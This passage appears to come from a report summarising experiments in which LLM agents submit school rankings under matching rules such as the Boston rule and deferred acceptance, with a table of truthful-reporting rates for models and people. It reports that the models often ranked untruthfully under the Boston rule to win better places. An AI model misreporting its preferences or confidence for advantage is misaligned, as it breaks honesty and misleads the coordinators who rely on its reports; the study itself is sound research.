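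Under the Boston rule, an applicant can gain by lying about its preferences. Suppose an applicant prefers school X to school Y. X prefers someone else who also ranks X first, while Y prefers this applicant to its other candidates. If the applicant honestly lists X first, X rejects it, and by the time it applies to Y, another student has permanently taken the place. Listing Y first would have secured that place. Deferred acceptance removes the problem by making every acceptance provisional until the end. The applicant can apply to X, be rejected, and still displace the weaker candidate at Y, so it loses nothing by being honest.

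Hoshino and colleagues used GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 100 trials in each setting. All agents knew one another's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy to find as possible. The figures for people come from earlier experiments.

| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Truthful rankings, models | Truthful rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
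| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |

The efficiency-adjusted rule reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that blocked someone else without helping the applicant. The models ranked truthfully much less often under the Boston rule than under any of these, and their lies often got them a better place. A general habit of honesty would have produced truthful rankings under every rule, so it does not easily explain this pattern.

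The models also did not reliably maximise their payoffs. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, many of their lies left them worse off. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities at different schools, lying can never help, yet Gemini's rate of truthful rankings was mostly between 70% and 90%. Truthful rankings were about 4 percentage points less common when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical.

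These results give some support to payment rules that make honest confidence reports a dominant strategy, such as compensated scoring. They fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that models mostly chose the best-paying report once a tool had calculated the payoffs. But ranking schools differs from reporting confidence in ways that could matter. The agents read their true preferences in the prompt, whereas an agent reporting confidence has to estimate its own chance of being right. Training has probably also left models with stronger habits about how confident to sound than about how to rank schools. Finally, an agent can lose its place by submitting a false ranking, while a small exaggeration of confidence barely worsens its expected Brier score.

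The models may also have recognised the rules instead of reasoning through them. Their reasoning sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. Deferred acceptance dates from 1962, and many textbooks cover it. The audited pivot mechanism and WALLA both date from 2026, so a model has had far less chance to read that truthful reporting is the best strategy under them. A coordinator that adopts a new rule like these would be wise to show agents the payoff from each report, as Zhou and colleagues did, and then check whether the reports change.
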